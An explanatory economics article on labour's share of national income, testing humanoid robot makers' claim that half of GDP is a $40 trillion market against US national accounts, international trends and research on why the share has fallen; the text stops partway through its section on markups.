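# Labour's share of national income as a measure of the work humanoid robots could take over

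## What is labour's share of national income, and why is it used to size the market for humanoid robots?

Labour's share of national income, or the labour share, is the fraction of an economy's income that people receive for their work. It includes wages, benefits and an estimate for the self-employed. In advanced economies it ranges from a little over half to about two thirds, depending on the definition. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and firms. Economists have argued about this split since David Ricardo, who in 1817 considered it the principal problem of political economy. More recently, makers of humanoid robots have used the labour share to estimate the size of their market. They reason that if half of a country's income pays for human work, the potential market for machines that can do that work is half of the country's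 income.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the new goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Brett Adcock, founder and chief executive of the US robot maker Figure AI, says that half of GDP goes on paying people to work, which makes "a marketplace of $40 trillion a year". He says his company is in "the human-labor business". The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis quotes him in Abundance360's *Meet the Top 16 Humanoid Robots Shaping the Decade Ahead* (2025).

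### Adcock's claim and its hidden steps

The same number appears in Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*, which Adcock wrote as a founding plan. He first puts "manual labor compensation" at about 50% of global GDP, or $42 trillion a year, but later calls the same half of GDP "human labor". The two quantities are very different, because only human labor includes the pay of accountants, teachers and programmers. In Sourcery's 2026 interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, he put annual wages worldwide at $30 to $40 trillion and predicted "tens of trillions of revenue" for a company whose robots work well.

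The dollar amounts do not match the claimed half either. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a chart of International Monetary Fund projections, puts the world economy at $123.6 trillion. Half of that is about $62 trillion, and $40 trillion is just under a third. Figure's $42 trillion is half of $84 trillion, so it was probably calculated when the world economy was smaller. A true half would give Adcock a bigger market, but the mismatch suggests that he multiplied world GDP by a rule of thumb instead of adding up what workers earn.

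Getting from the labour share to a $40 trillion market takes five steps:

1. Half of GDP really is pay for work.
2. The work is physical.
3. Robots can do it.
4. Robots can do it for less than people charge.
5. The company that sells the robots collects what employers used to pay in wages.

The labour share is evidence for only the first of these. For instance, it does not separate physical work from desk work. TIME's *Brett Adcock* puts the number of US jobs that involve manual labour at more than 20 million, which may be far below the size of the whole workforce.

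The last two steps also conflict. Adcock writes that as robots join the workforce, the cost of labour will fall until it equals the price of renting a robot. If he is right, employers will no longer spend $42 trillion on that work, so robot sellers cannot collect that much. Diamandis expects a humanoid to lease for about $300 a month. At $3,600 a year each, the industry would need to lease about 11 billion robots to take in $40 trillion. Adcock and Elon Musk have talked of ten billion humanoids by 2040, so that revenue is not absurd on their own assumptions. But it depends on the number of robots and their price, and today's wages do not determine either.

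Adcock is describing an addressable market, the yearly spending that a product could in principle compete for. This differs from the sales the product will make. Diamandis collects estimates of the humanoid market that range from $38 billion to $24 trillion.

### What a general-purpose humanoid robot is

A general-purpose humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine meant to do many different physical jobs in places built for people. The robot arms that weld car bodies, by contrast, repeat a few motions in a space that engineers have arranged around them. Adcock thinks companies can get robots into the physical world either by building special surroundings for millions of kinds of specialised machine or by building one kind of machine that fits human surroundings. He chose the second, so Figure builds robots with two legs, two arms, hands and a screen for a face. Figure says it wants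 its hardware to match the physical ability of a non-expert human, which it measures by range of motion, payload, torque, speed and the energy used to move about.

Robot makers disagree about how human the shape has to be. Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, walks on bird-like legs with knees that appear to bend backwards, and Fortune (2023) contrasted it with the "purist" approach at Figure. The founder of the start-up Cobot has dropped legs, and told Fortune (2024) that wheels cost less and are more practical for many tasks. The choice of shape matters to the market claim because a wheeled robot with two good arms could do the same paid work as a humanoid. Robots could therefore take over a large part of the world's physical work, with humanoids doing only a modest share of it.

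"General-purpose" so far describes the aim. When Figure announced "the world's first commercially viable general purpose humanoid robot", Ackerman (2023), in *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*, pointed out that the robot did not yet exist. The hardware now exists. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported in November that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03. Adcock, Figure's CEO, says the test for a home robot is seven to ten hours of work every day without failures or human help. No company had demonstrated this reliability when Sourcery interviewed him.

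### From GDP to the labour share

National accounts can at least show whether half of GDP is pay for work, because every sale is also income for somebody, as the economist Timothy Taylor explains on his blog, Conversable Economist. Statisticians can therefore calculate GDP by adding up either what an economy produces or what workers, owners and governments receive from producing it.

*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) lays out the US accounts for 2019 in this second way. GDP was $21,521 billion, and the largest part of it, $11,448 billion, was compensation of employees. Besides take-home pay, this includes bonuses, tips, severance payments, benefits in kind, some stock options, and what employers pay into pensions and social insurance. Capital income is what owners receive, mainly corporate profits ($2,470 billion), rents ($685 billion) and interest ($515 billion).

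Another $3,480 billion was depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and software lose in a year through wear and obsolescence. GDP includes it because firms have to produce the replacements. But nobody can spend it on anything else, so the accounts also give national income net of depreciation, which was $18,281 billion. National income is what a country's citizens earn at home or abroad, whereas domestic income comes from production inside its borders, whoever owns the factors of production. The two totals are nearly equal for the United States.

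Two items do not clearly belong to either labour or capital. Taxes on production, such as sales taxes, property taxes and import duties, came to $1,480 billion after subtracting subsidies. They are part of the price of goods, but the money goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. Proprietors' income, which the self-employed earn from their businesses, came to $1,554 billion. It combines pay for their work with a return on their capital.

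The measured labour share depends on how an economist treats depreciation and these two items. The table shows the possible results, using 2019 figures in billions of dollars.

| Treatment | Labour income | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation over GDP, no adjustment | 11,448 | 21,521 | 53% |
| Taxes removed, all proprietors' income treated as capital income | 11,448 | 20,041 | 57% |
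| Taxes and proprietors' income both removed | 11,448 | 18,487 | 62% |
| Taxes removed, all proprietors' income treated as labour income | 13,002 | 20,041 | 65% |
| Compensation over net national income, no adjustment | 11,448 | 18,281 | 63% |
| Net national income with both items removed | 11,448 | 15,247 | 75% |

All six rows describe the same country in the same year. Adcock's "half" is close to the first row, which is the simplest measure and the lowest. Economists more often quote a figure close to the third. Leaving an ambiguous item out of the total gives the same labour share as splitting it between labour and capital in the same proportions as the rest. Karabarbounis considers this a reasonable way to treat the taxes.

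The higher percentages can be misleading when used to estimate the wage bill, the total money paid for labour. Multiplying GDP by 62% gives about $13.3 trillion, but employers paid only $11.4 trillion. Roughly $1 trillion of the difference is an estimate of what the self-employed earned by working. The other $0.9 trillion is tax that the calculation assigns to labour, though no worker received it. The compensation figure is therefore a safer starting point.

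### Splitting the income of the self-employed

Karabarbounis illustrates the problem of proprietors' income with an Uber driver. The tax authority sees only the driver's receipts less expenses. Part of that income is a return on the hours spent driving, and part is a return on the car, which the driver could have leased to someone else or sold to invest the money. The accounts don't separate the two, so economists have to assume a split.

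One method assumes that the self-employed earn the same wage as employees. Suppose a self-employed taxi driver earns $50,000 a year after expenses for 2,000 hours of work, and taxi firms pay their drivers $18 an hour. The driver's labour income is then $36,000, and the other $14,000 is a return on the car. Another method assumes that labour's share of income is the same for the self-employed as for firms. If 80% of taxi firms' income goes to labour, then 80% of the driver's income, or $40,000, is labour income.

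Karabarbounis prefers the same-share method. He sees no reason why the technology of driving passengers should change when a driver leaves a firm to become self-employed. The same-wage assumption is also hard to reconcile with evidence that many people value self-employment for reasons other than money. If they earned the same wage as employees and also had independence, they would be better off than employees.

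The same-wage method can also produce impossible results, because it multiplies hours by a wage regardless of how much the business earned. *Estimating the US labor share*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), acknowledges that the pay assigned to US proprietors exceeded their entire income in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 and in two more in 1991. This implies that their capital earned a negative return. The BLS, which produces the official US series, still uses the method because it needs only data on hours and pay, which are available in time for quarterly publication.

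A separate annual BLS series avoids the problem. The agency estimates proprietors' labour income from employees' wages, and their capital income from the rate of return that corporations earn. It then scales both estimates so that they add up to what proprietors actually received. The series is published with a delay of about 16 months.

The choice moves the labour share for the United States as a whole by a few percentage points, within the table's limits of 57% and 65%. The effect is much larger in some industries. The labour share of US agriculture averages less than 30% if none of farmers' proprietors' income counts as pay, but more than 60% if part of it does. Any labour share for the whole world, including Adcock's half, should therefore be treated with caution, because farmers and small traders make up much of the workforce in poorer countries. International accounts do not list proprietors'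 income separately, so researchers substitute the surplus of unincorporated businesses, although some of those businesses already pay their owners a wage. In the international data that Karabarbounis uses, Mexico's labour share has stayed below about 45% for decades, while that of the United States has been around 60% or higher.

Some economists avoid the problem by looking only at corporations, which have no proprietors in the US accounts. The corporate labour share is compensation divided by corporate value added, which is sales minus production taxes and the cost of bought-in materials and services. This measure covers between 50 and 60% of US GDP, but it still misses some income from work. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein describes how changes in tax law encouraged owners to reorganise their firms and take their earnings as profit instead of salary, which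 the accounts record as capital income. Many of these owners work in professional services, finance and health care, where the owner and the worker are often the same person.

### Housing, government and the official US series

Housing lowers the labour share because almost everything it adds to GDP is capital income, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. In US real estate, labour received about 8% of value added on average between 1987 and 2021. Some economists leave housing out for this reason, and because the assumed rents are hard to measure.

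Including government raises the labour share. A school or a police force has no sales from which to calculate profit, so the accounts set its output equal to staff pay plus depreciation and record no net return on its buildings and equipment. Measured this way, labour's share of government value added averaged 81% over the same years. When statisticians add an estimated return on public assets, the share falls to 61%, although the staff and assets are the same.

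The best-known series on labour's share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers the nonfarm business sector, about 75% of the US economy. It excludes farms, general government, non-profit institutions, private households and the rent that homeowners are treated as paying themselves. The bureau leaves out government, households and non-profits because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what they pay their workers, so comparing pay with output would be circular.

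A percentage from this series therefore covers only the business sector. The figure for the third quarter of 2016 was 58.4%, and it would be a mistake to multiply it by the whole of US GDP. Headlines about the US labour share's record lows in 2026 also depend on which series they use, because a record low in one may not be a record low in another.

### Which measure suits which question

Karabarbounis recommends domestic income before depreciation for questions about production, such as how much of an economy's output goes to hired labour and how much to machines, because domestic technology and institutions shape that total and replacing worn-out machines uses real resources. When a robot replaces a worker, a wage becomes capital income. If the robot lasts only a few years, much of that capital income is depreciation, which this measure includes. Software and computers have already had this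 effect. They lose value faster than buildings do, and as firms bought more of them, that alone lowered the labour share of gross income.

National income is the right measure for questions about inequality because it includes what citizens earn abroad. It is less clear whether to subtract depreciation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that the net figure may better show workers' share of what is available to consume. Karabarbounis is not persuaded, because depreciation is itself an estimate, so subtracting it adds error, and because one year's net income is a poor guide to how well owners will live over time.

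The labour share is a poor measure of inequality, however it is defined. A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labour income, so the share can rise while most workers fall behind. Workers also own houses and company shares, and the income from these counts as capital income.

Sizing a market for robots is closer to the production question, but it needs a sum of money more than a ratio. The best starting point is what employers in a given industry spend on compensation. The robot maker Figure names manufacturing, shipping and logistics, warehousing and retail as its first targets. Karabarbounis's industry averages for 1987 to 2021 put the labour share at 56% in manufacturing, 71% in transportation and 78% in retail. Multiplying each share by the industry's weight in the US economy and adding the results gives labour income of about 14% of total value added. That is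 far below one half, even though it includes managers and office staff as well as the people who lift and carry.

Unlike wages, the imputed pay of the self-employed is not in any employer's budget, so a robot maker could win it only by selling to the self-employed or by taking their customers.

The labour share can also make the market look too small. GDP excludes the unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care that people do in their own homes, so the labour share does too. Yet Figure counts the world's 2.3 billion households among its main long-term opportunities, and a robot that did housework would mostly replace this unpaid work.

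## How has labour's share moved in advanced economies?

Labour's share of national income has been falling since about 1970, at least in the United States, so a robot maker estimating what employers pay for work can't multiply every year's GDP by the same fraction. For much of the twentieth century, economists thought the share hardly moved. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability in the United Kingdom and the United States from the 1910s to the 1930s "a bit of a miracle", and in 1957 Nicholas Kaldor argued that this stability was one of the basic facts of economic growth. Robert Solow disagreed a year later, suggesting that it "may be an optical illusion".

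### The long American record

Karabarbounis tracks six measures of the US labour share from 1929 to 2022. All six fell after the Second World War, typically by 6.9 percentage points. He calculates the declines from smoothed trends because single years can be misleading. On his preferred measure for the whole economy, for example, the labour share was 9.1 points lower in 2022 than in 1946, but its trend fell by only 6.5 points.

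The table shows four of the versions. The middle columns give the change in percentage points per decade, and the last column gives the total change in the trend.

| Measure | 1946–1970 | 1971–1995 | 1996–2022 | Total, 1946–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employed given the same labour share as firms | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −6.5 |
| Whole economy, self-employed given the same wage as employees | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −9.3 |
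| Whole economy without housing | +0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Corporations only | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 | −7.2 |

Most of these measures barely moved between 1946 and 1970, which fits the claim Kaldor made during those years. The corporate share stayed flat for another 25 years, then fell faster than any other measure.

The pre-war record gives more support to Solow. Between 1929 and 1945 the labour share rose by 3 percentage points per decade on Karabarbounis's preferred whole-economy measure, but fell by 3.2 points per decade in corporations. He attributes most of the difference to the growth of the corporate sector, which pays out more of its income to labour than the rest of the economy. Corporations' share of GDP grew by almost 10 points between 1929 and 1970, which raised the national labour share even when the labour share within corporations was not rising.

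The more recent fall happened within industries. Karabarbounis compares each industry's average labour share in the first half of 1987–2021 with its average in the second half. The share fell in 16 of 20 industries, and shifts in activity between industries explain almost none of the national decline. Several of the largest falls were in industries Figure wants to supply with robots. The share fell by 11.6 percentage points in manufacturing, 8.4 in transportation and 7.1 in retail.

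Averages over the whole period therefore overstate the share of income that goes to workers in these industries today. Manufacturing's labour share averaged 56% over all 34 years, but about 50% in the second half. For the same reason, the earlier estimate that pay in Figure's target industries equals about 14% of US value added is probably somewhat too high.

### Record lows in the official series

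The official quarterly series for nonfarm business also fell slowly at first and then quickly. In an older table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share was 65.8% at the start of 1947 and 62.8% at the end of 2000. It dropped below 60% in 2005 and reached 56.0% in late 2011. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

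The bureau's separate annual series for private nonfarm business has higher levels but a similar decline, so it is not specific to the quarterly method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* puts labour at 67.8% of the total cost of production in 1987. The bureau's figure for 2024 is 58.3%, a fall of more than nine points.

In 2026 the quarterly series set several record lows, but revisions make these hard to compare. The first-quarter share was 54.1% in the preliminary data, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered this to 53.7% in June. In August the Bureau (2026) estimated the second-quarter share at 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and later revised this to 52.8%.

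The third-quarter share was 53.0%. This was higher than the figure first published for the second quarter, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) described it as the lowest in the series. The government had revised the national accounts back to 2021 at the end of September, which raised the second-quarter share. The bureau also publishes the series as an index in *Nonfarm Business Sector*. The last column of the table is that index scaled to the 53.0% figure.

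| Quarter of 2026 | First release | Next revision | Level implied by the November index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third | 53.0% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

On consistent data, labour's share fell by about 0.4 points between the second and third quarters, although comparing the first releases would show a slight rise. The 52.7% comes from the revised edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, which also lowered the estimate of hourly pay growth in the second quarter.

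A quarter first reported as a record low can also lose that status when the data are revised. In January, *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. Four months later, the preliminary 54.1% was also a record low, so the bureau must have raised the earlier figure in the meantime.

Estimates for earlier years also appear to have been revised. The current index implies an average of about 56.5% for 2017, while the older table has 58.4% for the third quarter of 2016. Labour's share is unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly, so most of the difference is probably due to revision. A change of a few tenths of a point from one quarter to the next is therefore weak evidence that the share has really moved. The long decline is much larger than any of these revisions.

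The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of labour's share fell from 99.6 in the last quarter of 2019, just before the pandemic, to 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026, which is a fall of a little over three percentage points in the share itself. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, examined whether this decline was new. As Scheid reports, it found that the share had fallen in much the same way as around earlier recessions, with the decline again occurring within industries. Richard Audoly, one of the New York Fed economists who wrote it, said that the share seemed to be coming down "across all industries".

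### Why another headline says 49.6%

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) gave a lower figure for the third quarter, with employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is GDP measured by adding up incomes.

Most of the gap between 49.6% and roughly 53% comes from the treatment of self-employed people's income. The lower figure includes only employees' pay, while the nonfarm business series adds an estimate for the work of proprietors. In 2019 proprietors' labour income was worth roughly $1 trillion, so including it would have raised the whole-economy share by four to five points, which is more than the gap.

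Differences in coverage probably offset some of this. The 49.6% figure includes government, which raises the labour share, and housing, which lowers it. The nonfarm business series leaves out both.

International Business Times adds that labour's share is on track to fall below one half in 2026. It calls this the first such year since records began in 1929, which is slightly wrong, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* puts employee compensation at 49.5% that year. The share rose to a peak of 58.4% in 1970, then averaged 56.2% in the 1990s and about 52.9% in the 2010s. The Bureau has since put 2025 at 50.9% and revised 2024 down from 51.9% to 51.4%.

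The similarity between the 1929 and 2026 shares is misleading because this series leaves out everything the self-employed earn, and far more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, many of them on farms. As people moved from farms and family shops into paid jobs, their earnings began to count, which pushed the series up. Between 1929 and 2022 it rose by 2.2 points. Over the same years Karabarbounis's preferred measure fell by 1 point, and the measure in which the self-employed are counted as earning an employee's wage fell by 8.2 points. He cautions that the early data on how much the self-employed worked are poor, and that this may explain part of the 8.2-point fall. Even so, now that most workers are employees, a share of 49.6% means that less income goes to work than the same share meant in 1929.

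Brett Adcock's claim that half of GDP pays for human work is now almost exactly right for the United States on the narrowest measure of labour's share. In 1970 it would have been more than eight percentage points too low.

### Levels and directions in other rich countries

Karabarbounis uses the Penn World Table, a database economists compile from national accounts, to compare countries. He applies his same-share method to the self-employed where the data allow. The table gives the approximate range and direction of the labour share in the G7 economies from 1950 to 2019.

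| Country | Approximate bounds | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 60–80% | down |
| France | 60–70% | down |
| Germany | 60–75% | down |
| Italy | 50–60% | down |
| Japan | 54–62% | down |
| United Kingdom | 54–60% | up |
| United States | 58–66% | down |

A single figure of half of GDP therefore fits Italy better than France or Germany. The United Kingdom is the only G7 country where labour's share rose. Among the world's 16 largest economies, the share also rose in Brazil and Russia but fell in the other 13, including China, India, South Korea and Mexico. Karabarbounis finds no obvious link between a country's decline and its location, level of development or initial labour share.

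He estimates that labour's share has fallen by about 6 points worldwide since 1980. This average gives larger economies more weight and covers 27 countries with about half of world GDP.

### Did the share fall everywhere?

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) seems to contradict this. It studies wages and automation in the United States and eleven other rich countries: Japan, the United Kingdom and nine members of the European Union, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain. In the United States, the labour share fell by an average of 0.1% a year from 1954 to 2019. In the other eleven countries, it rose by an average of 0.06% a year from 1995 to 2021, or roughly one percentage point in total.

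Much of the conflict comes from the starting year. Karabarbounis's own estimates shrink as the starting year gets later.

| Period | Countries | Part of world GDP | Average change, weighted by GDP | Middle half of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2019 | 16 | 39% | −7.8 points | −13.4 to −5.0 |
| 1980–2019 | 27 | 52% | −5.9 points | −9.7 to −2.4 |
| 1995–2019 | 57 | 85% | −2.6 points | −4.9 to +0.9 |

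The decline measured from 1995 is smaller partly because the period is shorter, but it was also slower, averaging about 1.1 points per decade compared with about 1.5 from 1980. The rows also cover different sets of countries, so subtracting one from another does not give a reliable figure for the years between.

The last row also shows that the two findings are compatible. In a quarter of Karabarbounis's 57 countries, the share rose by 0.9 points or more after 1995. Autor and Kausik find an average rise of about that size, so their eleven countries could include many from this quarter.

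Their group also leaves out many of the countries that lower the world average. They treat the United States separately and omit China, India, South Korea, Mexico, Canada and Australia. They include the United Kingdom, where Karabarbounis finds a rise. A world average weighted by GDP depends heavily on the United States and China, so it can fall even if labour's share in a typical European country does not.

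The treatment of the self-employed could account for another part of the difference. In the United States since 1996, assuming that they earn the same wage as employees makes the decline half a point per decade steeper than assuming that they have the same labour share as firms. Over 26 years that comes to 1.3 points, more than the entire rise in the other eleven countries, so another reasonable assumption could erase or double that rise.

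Housing affects the measured trend mainly outside the United States. Many researchers compare countries' corporate sectors, expecting them to exclude housing and self-employment. But outside the United States, the corporate sector in the national accounts includes some of both, so higher rents can look like a fall in labour's share of business income. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton removed housing and treated self-employment consistently across countries. On their measure, the US share still fell, while the share in the major European economies stayed roughly stable.

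Karabarbounis doubts that measurement problems can explain the decline across countries. He thinks it unlikely that most countries had the same changes in their housing and government sectors, or that labour's share fell for unrelated reasons in countries as different as India and the United States. This is a good argument against dismissing the decline altogether, but it is weaker against the point about housing, because housing costs did rise in many rich countries over the same decades.

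In his US figures, leaving out housing reduces the decline in labour's share from 1.6 to 1.0 points per decade between 1971 and 1995, but makes it slightly larger between 1996 and 2022. Housing therefore cannot explain the recent American fall.

The choice of sector probably matters less to this disagreement than to Gutiérrez and Piton's dispute with studies of corporations, because Karabarbounis's world figures and Autor and Kausik's averages both describe whole economies. Corporate and whole-economy measures differ in the United States, where labour's share has fallen since 1996 by 3.3 points per decade in the corporate sector and by 1.8 in the whole economy.

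The evidence that labour's share has declined since the mid-1990s is strong for the United States but weak for western Europe as a group. A forecaster who extended the American trend to every rich country would probably underestimate what European employers will pay for work.

### A smaller share of a larger wage bill

Employers can spend more on labour even while labour's share of income falls. The wage bill is the labour share multiplied by total income, so it grows whenever income grows faster than the share shrinks.

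In the third quarter of 2026, for example, hourly compensation in US nonfarm business was 4.5% higher than a year earlier and hours worked were up 0.2%, according to the November data, so total compensation rose by about 4.7%. The value of output rose by about 6.5%, with volume up 2.3% and prices up 4.1%. Because compensation grew more slowly than the value of output, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a 1.6% fall in the labour share, equivalent to about 0.9 percentage points. The December revision reduced the growth in hourly compensation to 4.2%, but total compensation still rose. After inflation, hourly compensation was up 0.7%.

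US employers paid $11.4 trillion in compensation in 2019, or 53.3% of gross domestic income. GDP is now about $33 trillion, so a share of 49.6% comes to roughly $16.4 trillion a year. The wage bill therefore grew by about $5 trillion, partly because of inflation, while labour's share fell by almost four points. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, the wage bill would be about $1.2 trillion larger.

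Labour's share can rise in a slump even as total pay falls. Between 1929 and 1932, employee compensation rose from 49.5% to 52.9% of US income, although millions of people lost their jobs and total pay collapsed, because profits fell proportionally further. The share alone would have suggested a growing market for robots, when employers had far less money to spend on work.

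## Why has labour's share fallen?

Labour's share of income can fall because machines take over work, or because firms raise prices, move work abroad or pay less for the same work. Only the first shows income shifting from workers to machines, so the cause matters to anyone who uses the decline to predict a market for robots. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) counted more than 12,000 works from the previous decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline", and concluded that economists still do not understand the cause well.

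### The elasticity of substitution

Much of the dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative prices change. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using 1% more machines per worker, the elasticity is one.

Suppose a warehouse company spends $60 on workers for every $40 it spends on machines, and the price of machines then halves while wages stay the same. The table shows how the company's costs change at different elasticities.

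| Elasticity | Machines per worker | Spending on machines per $60 of wages | Labour's share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | $20 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | $28 | 68% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | $40 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times as many | $48 | 56% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | $80 | 43% |

When the elasticity is between zero and one, the company uses more machines per worker but spends less on them, because the fall in price outweighs the rise in number. Cheaper machines then raise labour's share. When the elasticity is above one, the company adds so many machines that it spends more on them, and labour's share falls. When it is exactly one, the shares stay the same whatever happens to prices. Many economic models assume this case, known as Cobb-Douglas production.

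### Cheaper capital goods

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper capital goods. Since 1975, the price of investment goods such as machines and computers has fallen by about 25% relative to consumer goods. Over roughly the same period, labour's share of income in the world's corporations fell by 5 percentage points. Labour's share tended to fall most in the countries and industries where investment goods became cheaper fastest. From this pattern, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25.

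As a rough calculation, suppose capital starts with 36% of income and its cost falls by 25% relative to the price of what firms sell. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, labour's share falls by about 2.7 points, roughly half of the 5-point fall. If the elasticity is 0.7, labour's share rises by about 3 points.

Glover and Short (2019) estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour near or below one, which would mean that cheaper capital cannot explain the global decline. Grossman and Oberfield explain that the link between investment prices and labour's share disappears when Glover and Short either account for changes in interest rates or select the data differently. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because investment goods became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s too, when labour's share was stable. Many countries import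 most of their machines, so opening to trade can make capital cheaper while also changing the demand for workers in other ways.

Evidence from individual factories also points to a lower elasticity. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared US factories in places with different wages. Wages might differ because of the technology that local factories use, so they used wage differences with other causes, such as a climate that attracts workers. They estimated an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 for a single factory. When wages rise, factories with more machines also take sales from those with fewer, so their estimate for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7.

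On these estimates, the rising cost of labour relative to capital added about 0.1 percentage points a year to labour's share of US manufacturing income between 1970 and 1999. Other changes must have pushed the share down, by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010 according to Oberfield and Raval. They call this the bias of technical change, but it is whatever remains after they account for wages and capital costs, so it includes the effects of markups and trade as well as automation.

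Reviews of the wider literature also favour an elasticity below one. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which averaged 0.9. The average fell to 0.5 when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour large, statistically significant results, and to 0.3 when they also gave more weight to the methods they considered best.

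Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour vary widely because economists have to make assumptions about technology. If firms use more machines per worker, the reason could be cheaper machines or new technology that needs fewer workers. *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (Raval 2019) shows this with data on US manufacturing from 1970 to 2010. The estimated elasticity is 1.9 if technological change favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.56 if it steadily favoured one of them. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07.

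Karabarbounis still favours a high elasticity for the economy as a whole. He imagines an industry in which one firm uses only workers and another uses only machines. Neither firm can substitute machines for workers or workers for machines, so each has an elasticity of zero. But if the machines improve, customers move to the firm that uses them, and labour's share of the industry's income falls as if the elasticity were above one.

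This is a good reason not to apply a single factory's elasticity to a whole country, but Oberfield and Raval's estimate already includes customers moving between factories. US factories differ too little in their use of machines for this movement to raise the elasticity above one. Raval reports an estimate of 1.1 for India, where factories differ more. The US estimate covers only manufacturing, so it does not settle the question for the whole economy, but most of the evidence suggests that cheaper capital is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in labour's share in the US.

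If robot makers cut the price of machines that firms already use, firms may not spend more on them. Humanoids are supposed to do work that machines could not do before, which can affect labour's share differently.

### Automation of tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Automation lets machines do more of these tasks, which can lower labour's share even when the elasticity of substitution is below one.

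Suppose making a product takes ten steps that each cost $10. Workers do six and machines do four, so labour receives 60% of the total. The firm needs every step, so it cannot do more of one step and less of another.

- If the existing machines halve in price, their four steps cost $20 instead of $40. Labour's share rises to 75%, as in the first row of the table.
- If a new machine takes over one of the workers' steps for $9, workers receive $50 out of a total of $99. Labour's share falls to just over 50%.

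Machines can do the same work for less money, or they can take over work that people used to do. In the second case, the payment for that work goes to the machine's owner. Karabarbounis finds the same result in a more general model, where giving capital a larger role in production lowers labour's share at any elasticity.

David Autor and Anna Salomons tried to measure automation's effect on labour's share in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Autor and Salomons attribute a fall of about seven percentage points to automation, from an average labour share of 67%. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used productivity growth that industries had in common across countries, which also includes improvements that have nothing to do with replacing workers.

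Grossman and Oberfield also object that a comparison between industries misses any wage rise that all of them share. New technology may lower labour's share most in the industries where productivity grows fastest, while also raising wages throughout the economy. They calculate that Autor and Salomons's result is about what one would expect if almost all progress had made workers more productive, in which case higher wages would eventually return labour's share to its original level.

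Automation would support the case for humanoids more than any other cause, because income would have moved to machines as they took over the work. Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause of the decline, though he says this is not necessarily the dominant view among economists. Even if he is right, the machines responsible were mostly computers and specialised equipment, which does not show that a general-purpose humanoid can do the work that remains.

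### Large firms and higher markups

The decline happened mostly within industries. Autor and four colleagues argued in 2020 that "superstar" firms, which pay a smaller part of their revenue to workers, have gained sales from their competitors. This shift can lower labour's share of an industry's income even if the share stays the same in every firm.

Grossman and Oberfield describe a study of US manufacturing from 1967 to 2012, by Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent, that complicates this account. Labour's share rose in the median plant, and the overall decline came from plants whose labour shares fell as they grew. This suggests that the growing plants changed how they produced or priced their goods, as well as taking a larger part of the market.

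The strongest objection is that the growth of large firms also needs explaining. Autor and his colleagues found that productivity and patenting grew faster in industries where sales became more concentrated, so large firms may have won customers by using better technology. If a retailer grows because it automates its warehouses, part of the fall in labour's share reflects work done by machines, but if it grows because customers trust its brand, the fall is little evidence of what robots could do.

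Large firms may also charge higher markups. A markup is the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit. Its effect on labour's share follows from a simple formula:

labour's share = output elasticity of labour ÷ markup

The output elasticity of labour is the percentage by which output rises when labour input rises by 1%. If this elasticity is 0.65, a rise in the markup from 1.02 to 1.19 cuts labour's share of income from 64% to 55%, even though workers and machines still do the same work.

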